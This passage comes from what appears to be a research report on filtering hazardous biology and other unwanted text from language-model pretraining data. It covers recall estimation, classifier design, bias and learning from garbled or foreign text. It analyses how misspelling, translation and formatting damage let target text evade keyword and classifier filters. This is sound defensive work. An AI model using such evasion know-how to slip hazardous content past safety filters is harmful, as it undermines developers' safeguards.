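Small samples can make a poor filter look perfect. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes a search that finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 more among the 100,000 it doesn't retrieve, so its true recall is 25 percent. If a reviewer samples 100 of the unretrieved documents, there is about a 5 percent chance that none is relevant, which would make the estimated recall 100 percent. Across many repetitions with 100 documents sampled from both the retrieved and unretrieved sets, the average estimate is 31 percent. Webber points out that people evaluating their own search have an incentive to keep the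 sample small, because a smaller sample is less likely to include a missed document.

Estimates of how much target text a filter misses should include an upper limit as well as a best estimate. If a share p of the passed documents is target text, the probability that a random sample of n of them contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a p of approximately 3/n, which is the 95 percent upper bound when a sample contains no target text.

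In the biology filter, about 375 million of 410 million pretraining documents passed the blocklist. If a reviewer checked 10,000 of them at random and found no target text, the upper bound on the share of target documents among those that passed would be 3/10,000, or 0.03 percent, which is about 113,000 documents. The collection of sensitive papers that O'Brien and colleagues worked from has 24,453. If the blocklist had removed that many target documents, finding none in the sample would still be compatible with a recall as low as 18 percent.

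Legal reviewers have often used samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. Across 375 million documents, that margin is 7.5 million documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that a sample of about 2,400 documents may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee good recall.

Lowering the upper bound to 1,000 documents would require a clean sample of about 1.1 million. A language model could label that many, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in 10,000, experts would have to check about 110 false alarms. If the model recognised only 79 percent of target text, as GPT-4o did for toxic pages, the bound of 113,000 from a clean sample of 10,000 would rise to about 143,000. The model might also do worse on obfuscated text than on plain text, in which case a bound adjusted using its recall on plain text would be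 too low.

### Sampling where misses are likely

A developer can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by concentrating on documents that are likely to be misses. One method is to divide the documents that passed the filter into groups, called strata, and sample some more heavily than others. The developer then estimates the number of misses in each stratum and adds up the estimates.

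Suppose 1,000 target documents passed the biology blocklist, and 900 of them are among the one million passed documents most similar to known target text. A random sample of 10,000 from all 375 million would have a 97 percent chance of containing none. A sample of 10,000 from that one million would contain about nine. If it contained exactly nine, the developer would estimate 900 misses among the one million, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 400 to 1,700.

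This narrows the estimate for the likely stratum but not for the other 374 million documents. Even if a sample of 10,000 of those contained no target text, the upper bound for them would still be about 112,000 target documents. The overall bound falls substantially only if the developer also samples those documents heavily or has other evidence that they contain little target text.

Sampling documents just below a filter's threshold is one way to find target text it missed. For a blocklist that requires two listed terms, these are documents that contain exactly one. For a classifier, they are documents whose scores were almost high enough for removal. In *DETER* (2026), which uses medical text as its target, the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall would have left 15 percent of medical documents in the corpus. *DETER* used a lower threshold that left only 1 percent, so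 about 14 of every 15 documents missed at the higher threshold had scores between the two. Sampling near a blocklist's threshold is less likely to find translated or thoroughly misspelled documents, which may contain no listed terms.

Embedding similarity can find some of the target documents that a keyword filter misses. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A developer can rank the documents that passed the filter by their similarity to known target papers, then sample most heavily from the top. This can find documents that use synonyms, and a multilingual model may also find translations. A badly garbled document could still rank low if its embedding doesn't reflect its subject.

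For this reason, every document should have some chance of being selected. Dobi and colleagues follow this rule at Pinterest, where they estimate how often users see content that breaks the site's policies. A model gives each item a risk score, and riskier items are more likely to be sampled. The estimate then corrects for the uneven sampling, so an item that was 50 times as likely to be selected as another counts for one-fiftieth as much. This avoids systematic bias, but it makes the estimate unstable if harmful items have low scores, because a single one in the sample can represent thousands of items. Dobi and colleagues therefore check whether a few heavily weighted items dominate a result. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes an adaptive version of this approach, which labels documents in batches and uses the results to decide where to sample next.

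A developer can also divide the corpus by language, with separate strata for each language, for documents that mix languages, and for those that the language detector scored with low confidence. An English blocklist probably misses a larger share of target text in these groups than in ordinary English, and the groups may be small enough to sample thoroughly. If one million passed documents were mainly in Spanish, finding no target text in a sample of 10,000 would put the upper bound on misses among them at about 300. The reviewers would need to know both Spanish and biology, because any hazardous document they failed to recognise would be counted as clean.

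## What classifiers catch that keyword lists miss

A classifier filter scores a passage as a whole instead of looking for particular words. It can flag a page about baking that calls bread "the staff of life" and pass a news report that contains several listed words but no technical detail. Its accuracy in both cases depends on its training examples and the documents it receives.

### How a classifier scores a document

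O'Brien and colleagues based their biology classifier on ModernBERT-Large, an open language model with 395 million weights. This kind of model converts a whole passage into a list of numbers, rather than writing text as a chatbot does. They added a final layer that turns those numbers into a score between 0 and 1, then trained the model to score target text high and harmless text low.

They had 198,184 labelled documents for this, 67,517 of them target text. About two-thirds of the target examples were rewritten papers like those in the recall test. The harmless examples included texts on general biology, physics, law and computer security, which should help the classifier separate hazardous biology from other technical writing. Nearly 60,000 examples were pages from the pretraining corpus, again only ones the blocklist had flagged.

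ModernBERT can process 8,192 tokens at a time. The software splits longer documents into chunks, scores each chunk and flags the document if any chunk exceeds the threshold. This can catch a hazardous section in a long, otherwise harmless document, but it removes the whole document. Long harmless documents are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If each harmless chunk had an independent 1 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, a document of 20 such chunks would have an 18 percent chance of being removed.

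O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105 because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the data for the final stage of training, the blocklist flagged 9.36 percent of documents. The classifier confirmed 4.96 percent of all documents at that threshold, so it restored almost half of what the list had flagged. With a threshold of 0.5, which flags whatever the classifier rates as more likely hazardous than not, it confirmed only 2.02 percent.

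There were still many false alarms. Random samples of the documents removed at the low threshold include a report on oil prices that mentions Covid, a page about a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software. It is less clear how many hazardous documents the classifier wrongly restored, because the published precision and recall figures cover only the blocklist.

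### Why the classifier can't recover the list's misses

Engineers call this arrangement a cascade, because each filter receives only what the one before it flagged. Its recall is the product of two shares:

recall of the cascade = recall of the list × share of flagged target text that the classifier confirms

In a cascade, the classifier checks only text that the keyword list has flagged, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the list's. If the list flags 98 percent of target text and the classifier confirms 95 percent of that, total recall is 93 percent. O'Brien and colleagues accept this tradeoff and describe the classifier stage as producing fewer false alarms but more misses.

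For obfuscated text the limit is more serious. Suppose a list flags half of obfuscated target text and 8 percent of harmless documents. Suppose also that a classifier, if it scored everything, would flag 80 percent of the obfuscated target text and 2 percent of the harmless documents. These figures are invented. If the two filters make independent errors, the possible designs compare as follows:

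| Design | Recall on obfuscated target text | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| List alone | 50% | 8% |
| List, then classifier (cascade) | 40% | 0.16% |
| Classifier on everything | 80% | 2% |
| Remove what either one flags | 90% | 9.8% |

In practice, the two filters' errors are unlikely to be independent. A misspelling that hides a word from the list may also lower the classifier's score, and both filters may flag a harmless page about viruses. Whatever the overlap, the cascade's recall in this example is at most 50 percent, and the recall of the "either one" design is at least 80 percent.

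A developer can loosen the first stage, for instance by requiring one listed term instead of two before sending a document to the classifier. This would recover some documents in which most terms are misspelled, but not those that contain no listed term.

### What it costs to score every document

Creating and running the biology filter took 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. Half of that went to generating the rewritten training examples. Running the classifier on the flagged documents took about 0.25 percent.

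The cost of running it on everything can be estimated from the number of weights. A classifier needs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it scores, while O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 operations per weight and token when training their language model. If the classifier scores about as much text as the model trains on, the length of the corpus cancels out:

cost of scoring ÷ cost of training ≈ (2 × weights in the classifier) ÷ (8.32 × weights in the model)

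Scoring the text with a classifier of 395 million weights would take 1.4 percent of the compute used to train a model with 6.86 billion weights. With its other steps included, the pipeline would use about 2 percent of training compute instead of 0.83 percent. The share shrinks as models grow, so scoring the same text with the same classifier would add about 0.14 percent for a model with 70 billion weights.

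However, operation counts may understate how much processor time filtering takes in practice. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or some 2,900 processor-hours if all of them were in use throughout. That is 18 percent of the roughly 15,600 processor-hours it took to train one model. The share may be this high because the processors spent much of the run waiting for data or for the word search. A developer who wanted to score everything would need a more efficient setup.

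The classifier might also need new training examples, because it has learned from web pages that contain listed terms, and pages that passed the keyword filter may look quite different. The stratified samples described in the previous section could supply these examples.

### Classifiers that score the whole corpus

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They chose to score all the data.

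| Method | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies a written description of harmful content | Too high for a whole corpus |
| Holdout loss | Checks whether a model specialised in harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | High, since it also uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A much smaller language model, trained on labelled examples | Low enough for a whole corpus |
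| FastText | A simple model that learns from single words and pairs of words | Orders of magnitude lower |
| Named-entity match | Measures how densely listed names occur | Lowest |

They ranked most of these methods by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The prompted classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94. Chen and colleagues did not calculate F1 for the named-entity match because they designed it to catch only some kinds of harmful text, so they have no direct comparison between string matching and the classifiers.

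An F1 score also depends heavily on how much of the test set is target text. The biology blocklist scored 0.73 on one version of its test and 0.61 on the other, although its recall hardly changed. A classifier that finds 95 percent of target text and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless text would have an F1 of 0.95 on a test set that is half target text. In a corpus where one document in a thousand is target text, its precision would fall below 2 percent and its F1 to 0.04.

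The test documents were also artificial, and much cleaner than web text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones as answers to ordinary science questions, and a version of it without safety training wrote the harmful ones. On the real corpus, Chen and colleagues found that a two-step filter using both the fine-tuned and the prompted classifier worked worse than the fine-tuned one alone, even though the prompted classifier had performed best in the test. They suggest that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that a written description captures harm less well than labelled examples do.

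They also tried removing documents that either the fine-tuned classifier or the named-entity match flagged. This didn't consistently improve the balance between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping ordinary science, probably because the classifier had already flagged most of the documents with listed names. A keyword list may therefore add little to a good classifier that scores every document, at least when the names are spelled normally. The experiment doesn't show how many documents the classifier caught that the list would have missed.

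The filter in *Safety Pretraining* combines a small embedding model trained on labelled documents with Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model that follows a written scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Each document receives the higher of the two scores, so it counts as unsafe if either classifier rates it unsafe. Recall is therefore at least as high as that of the better classifier. The combination was a stronger safety filter than either classifier alone, but it scored more safe documents too high.

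On the same test, an older profanity checker and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, did very poorly. Part of that gap may come from definitions, because the scale also gives points for content such as unqualified financial advice, which a profanity checker isn't meant to find. Language models also make odd mistakes. Llama 3.1-8B, one of the models the researchers tried and rejected, gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

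### Short passages inside harmless documents

If a classifier scores whole documents, a developer who finds a few hazardous sentences in a long, useful text must either train on them or discard the entire text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoid this by scoring each token separately, so that a developer can exclude only the marked tokens from training.

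Models can learn from short passages. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. A hazardous paragraph in another language could similarly sit inside an English document.

One study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Nobody could label millions of tokens by hand, so the researchers automated it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features that each respond to a certain kind of text. A language model used short descriptions of the features to pick out about 600 medical ones. The procedure labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded unusually strongly. It then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker medical response, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. This lets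 it label the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not just the last word.

This method takes too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so Rathi and Radford used 8.2 million of the labelled tokens to train a smaller classifier. It combines a language model that processes text left to right with one that processes it right to left, so each token's score depends on the words on both sides. The classifier can therefore distinguish "virus" in a medical paper from "virus" in a computer manual, which a keyword list cannot do.

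On ordinary educational web pages, the token classifier reached an F1 of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for one based on ModernBERT-Large. The biology filter wouldn't necessarily have done as badly, because O'Brien and colleagues retrained the whole model, while Rathi and Radford left ModernBERT's weights unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. Rathi and Radford's classifier for whole documents scored 0.941, but deciding whether a page is medical is a different task from marking which words are. The 0.894 measures agreement with automatically generated token labels, which contain errors.

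### Detecting obfuscated text

A classifier doesn't need an exact match, but unusual spelling can still cause it to make errors. Most classifiers process text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. "Bread" may be a single common token, while "br3ad" splits into fragments that rarely appeared together in training. The classifier may still identify the subject from the surrounding words, but a short comment has few of them.

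One remedy is to drop the vocabulary and have the model process characters directly. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) did this in *A New Generation of Perspective API* for Google's toxicity-scoring service, which began using their model for ten languages in December 2021. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

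The code-switching test used comments with at least a quarter of the text in each of two or more languages. On comments from the service's own traffic, the older version of Perspective had an AUC of 0.716 and the new model 0.902. Most of this gain probably came from training one model on many languages, since the older service used a separate model for each language and didn't support all the languages in the test. A multilingual model of similar size that used ordinary tokens reached 0.873. On a public set of code-switched comments, these two multilingual models were closer, at 0.945 and 0.939.

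Lees and colleagues also disguised English comments by replacing up to half of the letters. Every model did worse as more letters were replaced, but theirs stayed ahead of the others. After further training on comments with 30 percent of the letters replaced, its score recovered fully, to 0.860. A small token-based model reached 0.845, still 2.1 points below its score on plain text.

A high AUC on disguised comments doesn't guarantee good recall in a mixed corpus. If disguise lowers the scores of toxic and harmless comments equally, their ranking stays the same and so does the AUC. But a filter with one fixed threshold for all text would miss more of the disguised toxic comments.

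In a more recent study, *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) made three disguised versions of each of 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral Korean sentences. The resulting dataset, KOTOX, covers changes to spelling, script, spacing and symbols. The table gives the study's F1 scores for three toxicity classifiers before and after further training.

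| Further training | HateBERT, plain / disguised | RoBERTa, plain / disguised | XLM-R, plain / disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.79 / 0.57 |
| Plain sentences | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.92 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.54 |
| Disguised sentences | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Both | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.96 / 0.88 |

XLM-R, the only multilingual model of the three, shows the problem most clearly. Training on plain Korean raised its score on plain sentences from 0.79 to 0.95 but slightly lowered its score on disguised ones. A developer who tested it only on plain text would have seen a large improvement and missed the weakness. Training on disguised sentences raised its score on them to 0.90 without lowering its score on plain ones.

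These gains may not carry over to new kinds of disguise, because Lee and colleagues used the same rules to produce the training and test sentences, and people who want to evade a filter can invent other rules. The approach looks more promising for accidental damage, such as scanning errors, because a developer can reproduce a scanner's typical errors in the training examples.

Both studies used short toxic texts. A long technical document gives a classifier more evidence, and a paper in which only the specialist terms are misspelled still has the structure and the rest of the vocabulary of a paper. However, O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English, and suspect that translation exercises caused some of its false alarms. One document it removed consists of harmless sentences with French translations, including a sentence about drought monitoring. Running such a classifier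 on every document would not by itself make it reliable on foreign or mixed-language text.

### What disappears when a filter flags more

Filters with higher recall usually remove more harmless text too, and they remove it unevenly. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on English web pages from Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed. They grouped the people by gender and by whether their origin was Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

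| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
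| Quality classifier based on linked web pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The three toxicity classifiers removed far fewer mentions than C4's word list did, but two of them were less even-handed. C4's list removed mentions of Western women at 1.8 times the rate for Western men, while the ratio was 3 for FastText and over 4 for profanity-check. Only Perspective removed mentions of the two groups at close to the same rate. The quality classifiers instead removed more mentions of men.

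Some of these removals were surely correct, since the benchmark doesn't separate toxic sentences from harmless ones. Among Western women, the filters most often removed pornographic actors, an occupation that wasn't among the five most common before filtering, so the removal of sexual text explains part of the gap. The count also leaves out people whom a page describes but doesn't name, and the database contains more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners.

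The toxicity classifiers often disagreed. Profanity-check flagged 2,155 sentences and FastText flagged 2,649, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that FastText did. Together they flagged about 3,860 different sentences. If all of those were toxic, profanity-check found at most 56 percent of the toxic sentences and FastText at most 69 percent. Removing every sentence that either classifier flagged would raise recall, but it would remove 46 percent more sentences than FastText alone, including the false positives of both.

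O'Brien and colleagues argue that removing too much text when filtering out hazardous biology does little harm. Their blocklist removed 8 to 9 percent of documents, and the resulting model averaged 55.5 percent on four general benchmarks, compared with 56.1 percent for the unfiltered model. The model with the classifier in the final training stage averaged 57.9 percent. Most of that increase came from a seven-point rise on one benchmark, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, so differences of half a point probably mean little.

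The comparison has two limits. The filtered models saw some of the remaining documents again so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens, which means the comparison tests the effect of different text more than the effect of less text. Broad benchmarks can also hide losses in a narrow field. Most of the documents removed from the final training stage came from a collection of scientific papers, and samples of the removed documents include a study of hepatitis B patients and a review of Crohn's disease. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may have effects that standard benchmarks don't reveal. Chen and colleagues tested for such a loss and found that overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed their models' knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

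## What models learn from misspelled, scrambled and badly formatted text

Obfuscated text that passes the filters adds to a model's knowledge only if the model can learn from it. To do so, the model has to pick up a fact during training from a page that says "sourduogh", then recall it when someone asks about sourdough with the correct spelling. This takes more than understanding misspelled prompts, since a chatbot asked "how do I feed a sourduogh starter?" can draw on what it learned from correctly spelled pages.

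### How a misspelling changes a word's tokens

A misspelling breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens for a language model, as it does for a classifier. The model might receive "sourdough" as "sour" and "dough", but "sourduogh" as "sour", "du" and "ogh". Sperduti and Moreo point out in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) that if "person" is a single token, the model's input doesn't show that "peorsn" contains the same letters.

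The words around a misspelling keep their usual tokens. In "feed the sourduogh starter with flour and water", the words "starter", "flour" and "water" are clues to the meaning of the fragments of "sourduogh". But to connect the sentence with what it has learned about sourdough, the model has to combine those fragments into something close to its internal representation of the usual spelling.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) examines how models combine the pieces of correctly spelled words. Busigin and Pinter took words that Meta's Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, split each in two, and compared the model's representation of the last piece with that of the whole word. Most of the combining began in the second of the model's 32 layers, the processing stages that each token passes through. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, carries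 a signal from the first piece to the last, and another part of the layer merges the two. In twelve models, the combining was concentrated in the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers.

Depending on where a word is split, a model can fail to recognize it even when every letter is correct. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted sensible next words such as "technology", much as it did for the whole word. When the split was "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently taking the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

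Wrong letters make words harder for a model to recognise. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found that Llama 2 7B matched more than 80 percent of artificially split words to the right whole word at its best layer. When they swapped two neighbouring letters, or deleted or inserted one, the rate fell to about 40 percent. All these words were common enough to have their own token. Specialist terms often take several tokens even when spelled correctly, and Kaplan and colleagues could not recover 23 percent of such multi-token words from any layer. The match rate for misspelled specialist terms may therefore be below 40 percent, although a model might still use a word that this method fails to detect.

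### Reading altered text in a prompt

In 2023, Cao and colleagues found that GPT-4 could read text well even when the spelling was heavily scrambled. More recent studies have measured where this ability begins to fail.

In *Word Form Matters*, Chenxi Wang and colleagues (2025) scrambled long words in 7,556 passages, leaving the first and last letters in place, so that "relationship" might become "relatinioshp". They then measured how closely a model's representation of each scrambled word matched that of the original, with 1 as a perfect match. The match was almost perfect by the final layer when they scrambled a quarter of the inner letters, but reached only about 0.5 when they scrambled all of them.

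Hiding the rest of the sentence made little difference to these scores, which is surprising because context can reveal a lot about a word. Sperduti and Moreo hid one word in each of 2.6 million sentences and had BERT, an older Google model that predicts hidden words, choose between words that differ only in the order of their inner letters, such as "form" and "from". It chose correctly 96.6 percent of the time. But choosing between two candidates is much easier than recovering a word without being given any. Chenxi Wang and colleagues also measured only the representation of the scrambled word, so their scores could miss any help the model gets from context later, when it answers a question.

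Larger models generally handle typing errors better. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) started with questions that each model could answer and added errors to between 1 and 16 tokens. The larger models lost less accuracy. Size may help less with extreme scrambling. In the largest model that Chenxi Wang and colleagues tested, with 70 billion weights, the match between heavily scrambled words and the original words improved at first and then declined in the later layers, as if the model were processing them as unrelated words.

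How well a model handles scanning errors is harder to predict from tests on clean text. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) had models extract details from scanned documents and found that the best models on clean text were not always the best on damaged text. Severe damage could limit all of them. Models can also recover the meaning of a text without its exact form. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), models that received the scrambled characters of a fixed expression often explained it correctly but failed to restore the order. Recovering the meaning may be enough for a proverb, but the exact characters matter in a name like vitamin B12, which is a different vitamin from B2.

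### Training on shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues tested how bad text affects training by deliberately adding it to the sample of 670 million Common Crawl tokens they had used to compare quality filters. They added other Common Crawl documents with the words in random order. The largest addition was eight times the size of the original sample, which left only about a tenth of the documents intact.

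They trained models of several sizes on each mixture, going over the data repeatedly, and compared them with models trained on the pool alone. They mainly measured loss on three collections of ordinary text. Loss is a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

The smallest model, with 15 million weights, did worse with every mixture than with the pool alone. After about 11 billion training tokens, a model with 330 million weights had a lower loss with every mixture except the largest. The largest mixture had not caught up with the pool alone after 100 billion tokens, but its loss was still falling, and Mohri and colleagues expect that it eventually would.

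The gain is possible because shuffled text still shows which words occur together. In Mohri and colleagues' example, "The capital of France is Paris", "France" stays close to "Paris" in any order. They think small models confuse shuffled text with ordinary text, while larger ones learn to tell them apart and still extract something useful. Consistent with this explanation, when the shuffled text was twice the size of the pool, the model lost its advantage on a document's first token, where it can't yet tell whether the words are in order.

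The result suggests that new text in the wrong order can help a model more than another pass over old text. It doesn't show that shuffled text is nearly as good as ordinary text, because the added documents were new, while the model limited to the pool had trained on the same 670 million tokens about 16 times by the 11-billion-token mark.

Loss also doesn't measure whether a model can recall a particular fact. It can fall because the model has learned that "yeast", "flour" and "oven" belong together, even if the model can't generate correct instructions for baking a loaf. Shuffling the words in "leave for 60 minutes at 25 degrees, then bake for 35 minutes at 220" keeps all four numbers but removes the order that shows which is the baking time and which is the oven temperature. Technical instructions, including hazardous ones, depend on such details.

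*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that shuffling a sentence's words destroys much of its meaning. The paper measured how similarly different models represent the same sentences. The agreement score was 0.47 when both models received the original sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases, and 0.22 when one received the same words in random order.

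Shuffling words also wouldn't hide much from a keyword filter, because each word keeps its spelling and only listed phrases would stop matching. The closest everyday equivalent is a page on which extraction software has run two columns together. The experiment is therefore more informative about broken formatting than about misspelling.

### Training on scrambled letters and scanning errors

Sperduti and Moreo trained three small versions of BERT from scratch on English Wikipedia, the first on normal text. For the second, they put the inner letters of each word in alphabetical order, so "bread" always became "baerd". For the third, they sorted all the letters, giving "abder". They left words of fewer than four letters unchanged.

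| Training text | Average score after 500,000 steps | After 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal spelling | 0.712 | not trained this long |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.675 | 0.709 |
| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.694 |

With four times the training, the model that read words with sorted inner letters almost matched the average score of the model trained on normal text on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that this kind of scrambling preserves most of the information. But the normal model might also have improved with more training, so some of the gap could remain.

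This altered spelling is also much easier to learn than real misspellings because it is perfectly regular. "Baerd" appears everywhere "bread" would, so a model can learn it like any other word. Each model also received further training on the GLUE tasks, which don't test knowledge of facts from Wikipedia. The experiment shows that models can learn a language in altered spelling, but it doesn't show whether a model that learned a fact about "baerd" could answer a question about bread.

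Scanning errors are less regular. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model trained only on text from before 1931, all of which had to be transcribed from paper. In a scanned page from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "City" became "Cit4" and "everything" became "everytliinff". Levine and colleagues trained some models on old texts transcribed by conventional scanning software and others on the same texts transcribed by people. With equal computing power, the models trained on scanned text achieved only 30 percent of the performance of those trained on human transcriptions, averaged across 63 evaluations. Cleaning up the scans with simple search-and-replace rules raised this to about 70 percent.

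This comes closer to measuring what leaked text could teach, because the errors were in the training text and the evaluations presumably used clean text. However, the post doesn't explain how it combined 63 evaluations into one percentage, so the figure doesn't mean that the model learned 30 percent of the facts. The figure may also underestimate what a model would learn from a few garbled pages in an ordinary corpus, because the model could learn normal spelling from the other pages and use it to interpret the garbled ones.

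Many scans are far cleaner than the *Oz* page. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) is a corpus of about 3.1 billion scanned words of Polish text from before 1918. Its compilers looked for signs of damage such as a digit attached to a letter or a long word without vowels. They estimated that 1.57 percent of the words were still corrupted after cleaning, and found no document that was mostly noise. The true rate is probably higher, since an error like "brcad" for "bread" would pass these checks.

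At 1.57 percent, a 300-word page would have about five damaged words, and a model could probably learn almost as much from it as from a clean page. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), which added controlled amounts of noise to training text, likewise found that models tolerated moderate corruption. But a keyword filter would usually catch a page with so little damage if it contained several listed terms. A page as garbled as the *Oz* sample would be more likely to escape the filter, but a model would also learn less from it. Developers have more reason to worry about pages in which only the listed terms are damaged, because these can pass the filter with nearly all of their content intact.

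Formatting can affect learning even when the spelling is correct. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained models on documents about invented events, then tested them with questions whose answers they could not have learned elsewhere. Their accuracy improved least after training on structured lists of facts, and more after training on varied documents. Models might learn even less from a table that has lost its rows and columns than from a tidy list, but this experiment did not test damaged formatting.

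### How much an altered copy teaches

A corpus may contain both plain and altered copies of the same passage. Exposure equivalence is how much a model learns from reading an altered copy once, relative to reading a plain copy once. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured this for the memorisation of wording.

The researchers generated 100-token passages and continued training existing small models on text that contained one exact copy of each passage and several altered copies. They then tested how reliably a model's predictions revealed which passages it had seen, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. If ten altered copies had the same effect as six exact ones, for example, the exposure equivalence would be 0.6.

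| Change to the copy | Exposure equivalence |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| One random token inserted between all tokens | 0.21 |
| Blocks shuffled, changing the order of 10% of token pairs | about 0.53 |
| Passage paraphrased by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

The first two rows give results across four models, and the rest come from one of them, GPT-Neo 1.3B. Even heavily altered copies had some effect. Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced had more effect than one additional exact copy.

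These figures don't directly measure how many facts a model learns. Paraphrases scored low mainly because they shared fewer tokens with the original, but a good paraphrase can still convey a fact. For misspellings, the figures could overstate how much a model learns. If a page has errors only in its technical terms, perhaps five tokens in a hundred are affected, and a model could memorise most of the wording. It might still fail to connect the instructions with the usual name of the thing they describe, and so be unable to recall them when asked in plain words.

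Each passage in the experiment also appeared once in its exact form, so the results measure how much altered copies add to a clean one. But a filter might remove every clean copy and leave only altered ones. If it also removed most pages with the correct spelling of a rare term, the model would have few chances to learn that spelling, and a misspelled version would be harder to connect to it.

Models could train on more altered text if developers relax their quality filters. That is some way off for the full Common Crawl pool. Mohri and colleagues expect relaxing the filters there to improve models only at around 10³⁰ computing operations, about 2,000 times what they cite for the largest recent training runs. They still expect filtering to help when computing power is limited.

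Larger models may also learn more from garbled pages, as the 330-million-weight model did from shuffled text. But Mohri and colleagues suggest that large models tolerate bad text partly because they process it separately from good text. If so, a plainly worded question might not elicit some of what a model learns from garbled pages.

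## Whether facts learned in another language reach answers in English

GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, picked up some French from its training data even though non-English web pages had been filtered out. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues report training it on about 8 million pages, totaling 40 gigabytes of text. A language detector still found about 10 megabytes of French in that text, or roughly one byte in 4,000. Some of it was inside English pages, such as one quoting a speaker who dislikes the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum".

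The researchers gave GPT-2 a few example translations and then a new sentence to translate. They scored its translations with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word from a dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, where its strength in English helped. The best system at the time trained without paired translations scored 33.5.

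A translation test puts the content in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether a model can learn a fact from a French page during training and use it to answer an English question. If models can't do this, a hazardous page that passes an English keyword filter because it is in Arabic or Russian has little effect on the model's English answers.

### Foreign text in English corpora

Later studies found that English corpora often contain leftover foreign text. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language detector on every line of five English corpora and on part of a sixth, C4. They estimated that each corpus contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. C4 still had some foreign text even though its developers had used a classifier to remove non-English pages. Blevins and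 Zettlemoyer doubt that anyone can remove all foreign text from a large web corpus.

They also checked 200 of the detected lines from each corpus by hand. Most were entirely in another language, and others mixed English with foreign phrases or gave translations. The detector made mistakes too. In a corpus of stories, 55 of the 200 lines were plain English, often snippets of dialogue.

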